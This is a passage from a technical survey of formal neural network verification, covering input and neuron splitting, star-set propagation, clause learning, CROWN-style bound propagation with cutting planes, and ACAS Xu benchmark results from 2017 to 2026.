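| 0 to 1 | on | unstable | 1 | halve |
| 0 to 0.5 | on | off | 0.5 | drop |
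| 0.5 to 1 | on | on | 0.5 | drop |

In the last row, the symbolic bound is x − (x − 0.5), so x cancels and the answer is exact. Ordinary intervals would give 1, and repeated halving would have to cut that range into eight pieces to prove the property. The MIP proved it with only three cases but had to solve a linear program for each. With symbolic bounds, each case takes a few multiplications and additions.

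The choice of which input to halve affects how many boxes the search needs. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, review the options. Some verifiers take the input with the widest range, while ReluVal also uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each input affects the output. Neither measures how much of the error in the bounds an input causes. Kern and colleagues therefore score each input by

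s(xᵢ) = ½ × (width of input i) × Σ (|lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ|),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons j, and lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are the coefficients of xᵢ in neuron j's lower and upper functions. They halve the input with the highest score. On the aircraft networks, this made their verifier more than six times as fast as halving the widest input.

Kern and colleagues gained more by tracking some neurons as well as inputs. Symbolic intervals still lose information when two later neurons depend on the same unstable one, because the calculation may use that neuron's upper limit in one place and its lower limit in another. They give some unstable neurons their own variables, so that those neurons' contributions can cancel in later layers. The verifier substitutes each neuron's stored bounds only at the end. Adding too many variables makes the bounds worse, because each one replaces an expression in the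 inputs, and those inputs can then no longer cancel. The best setting used at most 20 of these variables.

Halving a box can loosen a bound, because the verifier may then approximate a ReLU with a different line or track different neurons. Kern and colleagues avoid this by keeping the larger box's bound whenever it is tighter.

Kern and colleagues note that their method is not complete. One reason is that halving may never reach the exact point where a neuron switches. Suppose the second neuron in the example switched at x = 1/3, and the property were y ≤ 1/3, where the maximum of y is exactly 1/3. Repeated halving never puts an edge at x = 1/3, so one box always contains that point in its interior and has a bound slightly above 1/3. Splitting on the second neuron would prove the property at once. If a property holds with some margin, however small, input splitting will eventually prove it.

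### Inputs or neurons

Whether input splitting is practical depends largely on the number of inputs. If a neuron adds up five inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's interval by 10%. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, the reduction is 0.06%. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for a five-input ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the image. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which presents ReluVal's successor Neurify, also says that input halving becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

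Neurify therefore splits on neurons. It approximates each unstable ReLU with linear functions, and a split creates two cases, one where the neuron's weighted sum is constrained to be positive and one where it is constrained to be negative. A linear program then bounds the output in each case, and its solution gives an input to test as a possible counterexample.

Neuron splitting suits images because robustness properties allow only small changes to each pixel, which leave most neurons stable. An ACAS Xu property may leave a large share of the network's 300 neurons unstable. Halving the range of one of the five inputs tightens the bounds on many neurons at once, whereas splitting a neuron directly fixes only that neuron.

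The number of inputs that vary is what matters, and a large network can have only a few. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition included image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, which control the distance to a car in the picture and some random variation.

Several tools use both kinds of split. Marabou's parallel mode splits the inputs if there are ten or fewer and splits on ReLUs otherwise. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once and repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain a counterexample.

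Input splitting is most likely to beat a MIP solver when few inputs vary, their ranges are wide and the property holds with a clear margin. Wide ranges make the MIP's relaxation loose, so the solver needs many linear programs with hundreds of variables. Bounding the network's outputs over a box of inputs is much faster than solving one of these programs, and a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. A MIP solver has the advantage when there are many inputs but few unstable neurons.

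### Pushing sets through the layers

Set propagation computes the set of all possible outputs instead of searching for one bad output. It starts with the input box and calculates what each layer does to the whole set. The verifiers nnenum and NNV both represent these sets as stars. A star consists of a centre c, some direction vectors vᵢ, and linear inequalities on the coefficients αᵢ. It contains every point

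c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. For an input box, each direction can stand for one input and each coefficient for that input's distance from the centre.

To apply a layer's weighted sums to a star, the verifier multiplies the centre and directions by the weight matrix and adds the biases to the centre. The inequalities stay the same. At each ReLU, it uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of the input z in the star. If z can't change sign, the ReLU either leaves that coordinate unchanged or sets it to zero. If z can change sign, exact propagation cuts the star in two along z = 0. It adds the inequality z ≥ 0 to one part and leaves the coordinate unchanged, then adds z ≤ 0 to the other part and sets the coordinate to zero.

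On the same two-neuron network, the first ReLU splits the interval [−1, 1] at x = 0. The second ReLU is off throughout the left part, so only the right part needs another split, at x = 0.5. From left to right, y is 0, x and 0.5 on the three pieces, so the exact output range is [0, 0.5].

The coefficients still describe the original inputs, so the verifier can trace any bad output back to the inputs that cause it. If the property were y ≤ 0.4, the verifier could use the three pieces to find that it fails for every x above 0.4. NNV can construct this complete set of counterexamples, whereas a MIP solver normally returns only one. The complete set is useful to an engineer who needs to know how large a fault is.

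The amount of computation exact propagation needs depends on how many pieces the input region contains. There are usually far fewer pieces than possible on/off patterns, because most patterns match no input. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. It divided the input square into 91 pieces, compared with 1,048,576 possible patterns. The number of pieces can rise quickly with more inputs. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, but 20 hyperplanes can cut a five-dimensional space into 21,700.

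Their own method moves from piece to piece. It starts at one input, flips the state of one neuron at a time, and uses a linear program to check whether any input produces the new activation pattern. In the example, only four of the 20 neurons marked a real boundary of the starting piece. The search can stop as soon as it finds a violation, whereas a verifier that propagates the whole input region through the network at once has no answer until it reaches the output. Set propagation can avoid much of this delay by following one piece to the output before returning to the next.

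At an unstable ReLU, the over-approximate mode keeps one star instead of cutting it. It adds a new coefficient for the output h and the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. The resulting star covers every case, but it also contains outputs that the network can't produce. If this larger set satisfies the property, the network does too. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive and the verifier must use a tighter method.

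Tools combine exact and approximate analysis. Kaulen and colleagues describe how NNV first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact propagation. The verifier nnenum also has several levels of approximation. The faster levels include zonotopes, which are like stars but let each coefficient vary independently between −1 and 1, so nnenum can find their limits by addition instead of linear programming. If the approximations fail, nnenum can still use exact splitting, which keeps it complete.

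Exact stars can beat a MIP solver when the region has few pieces and few inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, every linear program has five variables, while the MIP has a variable for each neuron's output and a binary variable for each unstable neuron. With thousands of input pixels, this advantage disappears and there are too many pieces to examine. A MIP solver doesn't have to examine every piece if one bound settles many of them at once. In the example, it never had to split on the second neuron.

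In 2026, NNV's developers entered a Python successor called n2v in the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who work on nnenum, entered a tool called vibecheck that combines stars and zonotopes with MIP solving and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. They built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues list it in second place, though a high rank does not prove that the code is sound.

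### Learning from contradictions

Branch and bound can repeat work. If two neurons can never be in a certain pair of states together, a search that splits on other neurons first may have to rule out that pair again in every branch. Clause learning records the impossible combination so that the solver can exclude it everywhere.

In the two-neuron network, the first neuron is off when x is at most 0 and the second is on when x is at least 0.5, so no input can turn the first off and the second on. The solver records this as a clause, "the first is on or the second is off". Whenever a later branch turns the second neuron on, the solver uses the clause to turn the first on immediately. In a network of 300 neurons, such a clause would exclude a quarter of all on/off patterns.

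The clause is valuable because it is short. Each extra neuron halves the share of patterns it excludes. A clause listing every split that led to the contradiction would be useless, since it would exclude only the branch the solver has just closed. The hard part is finding which splits caused the contradiction.

NeuralSAT, developed by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen at George Mason University, builds its search around clause learning. A component like a SAT solver splits on neurons by assigning them on or off states, then follows the consequences of the clauses. Another component approximates the network under those assignments and uses the resulting bounds and linear programs to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, the solver learns a clause and backtracks.

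*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT's developers then added checks for stable neurons, parallel search of several branches, and restarts. A restart abandons the current sequence of splits, which may have begun badly, but can keep the clauses the solver has learned. NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026. These ranks don't show how much the learned clauses contribute, because the tool also depends on fast bounds and parallel hardware.

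*PICID* (2025) gets its clauses from proofs that a case has no solution. The solver can often prove this by adding up a few of the inequalities to reach a contradiction. The clause can leave out any split whose inequality is not needed in that proof. According to *PICID*, earlier methods for finding short clauses either had to solve many linear programs or did not work inside a full clause-learning search.

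Clauses can also carry over from one query to another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies this to increasingly narrow queries. For example, an engineer looking for the largest safe δ around an input might first test δ = 0.1 and then 0.05. If a combination of neuron states can't produce a counterexample in the larger box, it can't produce one in the smaller box either. Clauses learned from the smaller box, however, may be wrong for the larger one. At every node, after computing the usual bounds, the verifier runs a SAT solver on the inherited clauses, which may close the node or fix the states of more neurons.

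A MIP solver can use the same information if someone writes it as an inequality. If the binary variables a₁ and a₂ equal 1 when their neurons are on, the clause from the example becomes a₁ ≥ a₂. Researchers use this idea to derive cutting planes from explored branches. Clause learning is most likely to beat an ordinary MIP search when a proof needs many splits and the same few neurons cause many of the contradictions. It helps little if the first bounds almost settle the property, or if every branch fails for a different reason.

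## Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* notes. They still use branch and bound, but they bound each case by passing linear functions through the layers instead of solving a linear program. This takes a few matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021 and most recently in 2026. Its name comes from a series of bounding methods, each building on the last.

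### From output back to input

The method replaces every unstable ReLU with straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output h lies below the top side of the triangle relaxation,

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

and above a line through the origin,

h ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

The second inequality holds because h = z ≥ αz when z is positive, and h = 0 ≥ αz when z is negative. The LP relaxation uses both lower sides of the triangle, whereas bound propagation uses a single line, a weighted average of the two.

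To find an upper limit on an output y, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. A neuron that is always on becomes z, and one that is always off becomes 0.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
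4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to the end of its range that makes the sum largest.

To get a lower limit, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and minimizes the sum in step 5. The lines depend on l and u. To find them, the verifier first runs the same steps on every hidden neuron as if it were an output, starting with the first layer.

ReluVal propagates symbolic intervals forward, from input to output. The advantage of propagating backward is that the verifier adds up all of a neuron's effects on the output before it chooses a linear bound for that neuron.

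*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method as CROWN. It allows a different lower line for each neuron and also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

### Improving the slopes

Take the two-neuron network again, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) with x between −1 and 1. The first neuron has a positive weight, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 replaces it. The second has a negative weight, so its lower line α(x − 0.5) replaces it. Together they give

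y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

| α | Linear bound on y | Largest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5x + 1 | 1.5 |

The best slope gives 0.75, which is also the LP relaxation's value. A poor slope gives a bound twice as large.

The verifier can find good slopes by gradient steps, much as training finds good weights. Below α = 0.5 the bound is 1 − 0.5α, so a step raises α. Above 0.5 the bound is 1.5α, so a step lowers it. A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and ordinary machine-learning software computes all the gradients together. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used this procedure, now called α-CROWN, inside branch and bound and reported running up to five times faster than the best verifiers of the day.

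### Adding the splits

Splitting a neuron determines its line exactly, but it also restricts the inputs, and the procedure above ignores that restriction. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a split may therefore not tighten the bound at all.

In the example, suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron. In the "on" case, x is at least 0.5 and the neuron's output is exactly x − 0.5. The bound becomes (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5) = −0.5x + 1. But step 5 still allows x = −1, where the bound is 1.5. This is worse than the 0.75 from before the split, because the verifier has evaluated the bound at an input outside this case.

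*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. In an "on" case z is never negative, so adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid. In an "off" case the verifier adds −βz instead. It then propagates the added term backwards through the layers with the rest of the bound.

For the "on" case of the example, the bound becomes

y ≤ −0.5x + 1 + β(x − 0.5).

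With β = 0.5 the x terms cancel, which leaves 0.75. The "off" case works the same way, as the table shows.

| Case | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with β = 0.5 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neuron off (x ≤ 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Second neuron on (x ≥ 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The verifier can also use the multipliers to close cases that contain no inputs. In the clause-learning example, no input turns the first neuron off and the second on. If both splits have the same multiplier β, the terms −βx and β(x − 0.5) add up to −0.5β, and the bound on y is 1.5 − 0.5β. Raising β lowers this bound without limit, so the verifier can close the case. CROWN without β cannot detect such cases, so *Fast and Complete* had to call an LP solver to guarantee completeness.

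Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the linear program for that case when both methods use the same l and u for the hidden neurons. If the verifier also improves l and u by gradient steps, its bound can be tighter than the linear program's.

### Why the cases fit on a GPU

Every α from 0 to 1 and every β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop improving them at any time, though stopping early may leave the bound loose. Wang and colleagues take 20 gradient steps per case.

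All the cases of a network also need the same sequence of matrix multiplications. They differ only in which neurons the splits have fixed and in the values of α and β, so a GPU can process them together in one pass. The main loop takes a batch of unsettled cases, splits one neuron in each, and bounds all the new cases together. It also runs the network on the input picked out in step 5 to check whether it is a counterexample.

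On small image classifiers, Wang and colleagues processed 256 to 4,096 cases per batch. For a residual network, they processed only eight per batch, probably because each case took far more memory.

The choice of which neuron to split matters even when bounds are fast to compute. In the example, splitting on the first neuron proves y ≤ 0.6 immediately, even with β = 0, while splitting on the second leaves the bound at 0.75 in both cases. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from that estimate and computes the bounds they would actually give. Switching from BaBSR to FSB cut β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds on one set of 100 properties.

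### Comparison with LP and MIP solvers

The 100 properties belong to Base, one of three small convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on all three networks against MIPplanet, a MIP solver adapted to neural networks, and against a branch-and-bound verifier that solves a linear program for each case. The time limit was one hour per property.

| Method | Base: solved, mean time | Wide: solved, mean time | Deep: solved, mean time |
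|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 32 of 100, 2,850 s | 54 of 100, 2,418 s | 60 of 100, 2,302 s |
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 64 of 100, 2,368 s | 51 of 100, 2,871 s | 61 of 100, 2,751 s |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 94 of 100, 226 s | 97 of 100, 118 s | 100 of 100, 6 s |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 97 of 100, 118 s | 98 of 100, 78 s | 100 of 100, 6 s |

The comparison is not fully controlled. The times in the first two rows come from other groups' reports, so the hardware differs. MIPplanet also picks the neuron to split at random, which makes it a weak representative of MIP solving. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with tightened bounds and a commercial solver's own branching rules, might have done better.

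Hardware alone does not explain the gap. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN with FSB still solved 96, 96 and 100 of the properties, in 249, 178 and 47 seconds on average. For Base, it examined 26 times as many cases on the GPU as on the CPU core but solved only one more property.

A second experiment isolates the value of solving the LP exactly by running the bound-propagation and LP methods on the same 200 test images. It measures how many images each method could prove robust on two adversarially trained networks.

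| Method | Digits: proved, time per image | Photographs: proved, time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with optimised α, no splits | 14.0%, 2.7 s | 21.5%, 5.5 s |
| Exact linear program, no splits | 14.0%, 40 s | 21.5%, 977 s |
| Semidefinite program, no splits | 43.4%, over 20 h | 32.8%, over 25 h |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5%, 21 s | 46.5%, 32 s |
| Upper limit, from attacks | 76.5% | 65.0% |

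The linear program used the same bounds on the hidden neurons as the first row and proved no more images, though it took 15 to 180 times as long. When the slopes were not optimised, the linear program helped slightly, raising the share of digit images proved from 1.0% to 3.5%. A semidefinite program is a relaxation that takes more computation but can capture links between neurons. Its figures come from the paper that proposed it. It gave much better bounds than the linear program, but splitting into many cases with looser bounds proved more images in a tiny fraction of the time.

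So giving up the exact LP loosens a single bound only slightly, but it can lengthen the search. Twenty gradient steps may not reach the best α and β, so some cases need a further split that an exact solution would have avoided. For the same reason, the verifier can fail to detect that a case contains no inputs and go on splitting it. β-CROWN is still complete in theory, because once every unstable neuron is split, the remaining problem in β is concave and gradient steps can solve it to any accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that in practice the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time long before reaching that point.

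The hidden neurons' bounds cause a larger loss. Recomputing l and u for every neuron in every case would tighten the triangles, but Wang and colleagues found this too slow and normally computed the bounds only once, before the first split. The split on the second neuron above was useless because the verifier still used the upper line it had computed for the first neuron with x ranging from −1 to 1. If it had recomputed that line for each case, both bounds would have been 0.5.

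### What MIP solvers still contribute

Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) that the best verifiers sometimes timed out on instances that a general MIP solver finished fairly quickly, occasionally without branching. They attributed the solver's success to cutting planes, which can link neurons in different layers. Bound propagation could not use these cuts, partly because most of them involve the binary variables that indicate whether a neuron is on, and the triangle relaxation eliminates those variables.

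Their method, GCP-CROWN, brings the binary variables back and gives every cut its own multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for every split. The earlier example had the cut y ≤ 0.5a₁, where a₁ is 1 if the first neuron is on. Since 0.5a₁ − y is never negative, the verifier can add any multiple of it to an upper bound:

y ≤ y + β(0.5a₁ − y).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5a₁, which is at most 0.5. This proves y ≤ 0.6 without a split.

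Zhang and colleagues get the cuts from an off-the-shelf MIP solver. They turn off its branching so that it only generates cuts, and run it on the CPU while the GPU searches through cases. With these cuts, α,β-CROWN became the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

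The weakness is that the MIP solver has to process the whole network. On a large one, it may not return a single cut before the time limit. BICCOS, the method that *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduced, therefore takes its cuts from the verifier's own search. If the verifier has settled the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, it adds

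a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

to the other cases. In general, if a settled case has p neurons on and some others off, the cut is

(sum of a over the neurons that are on) − (sum of a over the neurons that are off) ≤ p − 1.

Such a cut may exclude actual inputs, but only those the verifier has already shown to be safe. It can tighten the relaxation in a case that has not yet split on either neuron.

A cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more cases, just as a shorter learned clause does. BICCOS therefore scores each neuron's influence on the settled case and tries to drop from the cut those that are unnecessary for the proof. Before the main search, it also grows many shallow search trees from different starting splits, only to collect cuts. All cases share one list of cuts, so the verifier doesn't have to rewrite the list whenever a split fixes a binary variable.

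Verifiers also still use MIP solvers more directly. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN has a mode for smaller networks in which α-CROWN computes tight bounds on the hidden neurons and a MIP solver then completes the verification. Wang and colleagues reversed this order on fully connected digit classifiers with at most about 1,600 neurons, spending 80% of the time budget on computing some of the hidden neurons' bounds by MIP before running β-CROWN. They found the tighter bounds helpful there but say that MIP does not scale beyond such very small networks.

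### Clipping the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the outdated bounds on hidden neurons without a full new pass through the layers. Each split implies a linear inequality on the network's inputs, which the verifier already has from bound propagation. The method uses these inequalities to tighten the bounds.

The faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For a single inequality k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … ≤ c, the verifier bounds each input by setting every other input to the value that makes its term smallest and solving for the one that remains. For example, if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, neither can exceed 0.5. The verifier then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of all hidden neurons over the smaller box. For one network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds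 for a full pass.

Complete clipping keeps the inequality instead of replacing it with a box, and computes the best bound for each chosen neuron. With one inequality, the bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of a single multiplier, so the verifier can sort the breakpoints and go directly to the best one. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten simplex steps.

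Clipping can also use a bound that is too loose to prove the property for the whole box. With α = 0, the first bound in the example was y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. Its maximum is 1, so it doesn't prove y ≤ 0.6 everywhere, but it does prove it for x ≤ 0.2, where 0.5x + 0.5 ≤ 0.6. The verifier then only has to check x from 0.2 to 1. The first neuron is always on in that interval, and with α = 1 the bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the property without a split.

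This second use suits input splitting. Complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, and by 79% on the aircraft networks. The time saved is smaller because each case takes longer, and the total for lsnc fell from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to about 1,170 seconds.

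The largest gains were on harder control problems. For one simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region of states was larger, only the run with complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

The same experiments compare sources of cuts on image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of instances that each version proved, and the last column gives the highest percentage that any verifier could prove.

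| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With MIP solver's cuts | With BICCOS | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts matter most on oval22. The MIP solver's cuts and the BICCOS cuts proved the same number of instances there, but the MIP version took twice as long on average. The dashes mark networks too large for the MIP solver's cuts. BICCOS runs on these networks but adds only one or two percentage points, and clipping adds more. On CIFAR-100, a large share of the instances remains unsettled by any version.

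No later method has clearly replaced these. The description of α,β-CROWN for the 2026 competition lists BICCOS as its most recent cutting-plane method. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies how to choose splits, and *Closing the Loop* applies branch and bound to feedback systems that contain a neural network. *GEAR* (2026) uses linear bound propagation outside verification, as the basis of a GPU solver for general nonlinear optimization problems with bounded continuous variables.

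## Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Reluplex took more than two days to settle one of the harder questions about an ACAS Xu network. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. Both the software and the computers had improved, and the tools had also begun looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

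### The 2017 comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues began with eight simple queries on two of the networks. They used each query to check whether a particular output could reach a chosen value, and it always could. They gave every solver a four-hour limit.

| Solver | Kind | Queries solved | Times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | built for ReLU networks | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
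| Gurobi | mixed integer programming | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| CVC4 and Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they do not support ReLUs directly and use exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating point. Gurobi, which uses floating point, solved three queries, each faster than Reluplex did.

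The comparison is weak evidence against mixed integer programming (MIP), because the very large constant M in the encoding made the relaxation so loose that the solver could rule out hardly any cases until it had fixed most of the neurons.

Tjeng and colleagues measured a slowdown when they used one constant per neuron, which suggests how much tight constants matter. Even these constants came from computed bounds, so they were probably much tighter than the M used in 2017. But Tjeng and colleagues tested image classifiers, and the effect on the ACAS Xu networks could be larger or smaller.

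The answer to all eight queries was yes, so they measured only how quickly a solver could find a suitable input, not its ability to prove that none exists. A modern verifier would first try sampling or a gradient attack, which might have answered some of these queries without a solver.

### Reluplex on the ten properties

The main experiment covered 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex solved 166 of them in a total of 877,353 seconds, or about ten days.

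| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time (seconds) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | violated on 35 networks | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 2 | proved on 1 network | 463 | 88,388 |
| 3 | proved on 42 networks | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | proved on 42 networks | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
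| 7 | timed out | – | – |
| 8 | violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

A proof of property 1 took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, while a proof of property 4 took 5 minutes. The input regions probably explain much of the difference. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading and allows only narrow ranges for the distance and the other angle, whereas property 1 leaves both angles free. Property 7, which timed out, has the largest region.

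Reluplex needed about 570 splits per network for property 4 and tens of thousands for property 1. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, so each contradiction must have eliminated a huge number of them.

The single proof of property 2 used 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second, whereas every other row averages two to four per second. Either those splits were unusually easy or one of the two figures is wrong.

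Katz and colleagues treated only one of the two property violations as a real fault. They accepted the behaviour that violated property 2, but in the violation of property 8 the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. They planned to fix this discrepancy, which simulations had already revealed, by retraining the network.

So of the 36 violations that Reluplex found, only one led the researchers to conclude that a network needed correcting.

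### The same problems in 2025

The competition adds 15 instances to the original 171 and gives each tool 116 seconds per instance. For VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues let each team choose among cloud machines that cost the same. The teams whose tools appear below chose either 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), or 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G GPU.

| Tool | Machine | Reported as holding | Violated | Wrong | Correct, of 186 |
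|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 139 | 47 | 0 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 139 | 47 | 0 | 186 |
| nnenum | CPU only | 139 | 47 | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | CPU only | 139 | 46 | 0 | 185 |
| CORA | GPU | 137 | 46 | 0 | 183 |
| SobolBox | CPU only | 118 | 43 | 1 | 161 |
| NNV | GPU | 71 | 39 | 0 | 110 |

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is not among these tools, though it attempted the benchmark in 2024 and finished third in that year's competition overall. None of the 2025 entrants relied on a MIP solver alone, though α,β-CROWN can use one on small networks. The results therefore don't show how well MIP with tight bounds would do on this benchmark.

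Kaulen and colleagues number the instances but do not name the property each one tests. The verdicts are consistent with the order of the 2017 paper, which lists the 45 networks in sequence for each of properties 1 to 4 and then one instance for each of properties 5 to 10. If the instances follow that order, the last six compare with the 2017 results as follows, with times in seconds.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2025 | PyRAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2025 |
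|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19,355 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 180,288 | 4.7 | 64.4 | 19.7 |
| 7 | timed out | 32.7 | 31.6 | 94.6 |
| 8 | 40,102 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 87.6 |
| 9 | 99,634 | 2.9 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 19,944 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 19.5 |

On the five properties that Reluplex settled, nnenum was 10,000 to 38,000 times faster. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, but even a perfect 64-fold gain from parallel processing would leave a factor of about 600 for property 6. Individual processors did not become hundreds of times faster in eight years, so most of the remaining speedup must come from better algorithms.

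The 2025 times also include start-up, which now accounts for much of the total. α,β-CROWN takes about six seconds on a trivial network and took about eight on most of its proofs of property 1, so the verification itself took roughly two seconds. NeuralSAT took 18 to 22 seconds on most of the property 1 instances and 18 to 20 on nearly all proofs of properties 3 and 4, although property 1 had been far harder for Reluplex. For these tools, proof time on this benchmark depends little on the property.

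Finding counterexamples has become even faster. Reluplex took 39 minutes on average to find each violation of property 2, or nearly a day in total. In 2025, nnenum usually took just over a second, and NNV, which first tests sample inputs, usually took about two seconds beyond its start-up time. So most of these counterexamples are easy to find by testing, without a verifier.

### What the later tools found

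The new results settle the cases that Reluplex left unresolved. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Property 7 is false because the network used when the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds gives a strong turn the lowest score in at least one encounter.

This counterexample was harder to find than most. nnenum took 33 seconds and NeuralSAT took 95, while NNV and SobolBox apparently missed it. α,β-CROWN found it within half a second of starting up. The counterexample may reflect an error in the network, like the violation of property 8, or the original table may also recommend a strong turn there, which only someone with access to the table can check.

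Property 8 is still violated in the public files. If Katz and colleagues retrained the network, the corrected version did not replace the one in the benchmark.

The three networks excluded from properties 3 and 4 violate both. All seven tools settled these six instances, most of them almost immediately after starting up. For these networks, "clear of conflict" has the lowest score somewhere in each input region, which fits the explanation that no turn is needed when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute.

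The competition's other nine additions, which check property 2 on the networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", are harder. NNV settled none of them. This group includes PyRAT's only failure on the whole benchmark and SobolBox's only wrong answer.

The 2017 and 2025 results seem to disagree about property 2 on at least one network. Reluplex reported in 2017 that the property was violated on 35 of the 36 networks it checked and held on one, but the 2025 results contain proofs that it holds on at least two of the same 36. The cause could be a small difference in how the competition wrote the input limits, or rounding errors in Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge could make its answers unsound.

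### Whether the set still separates tools

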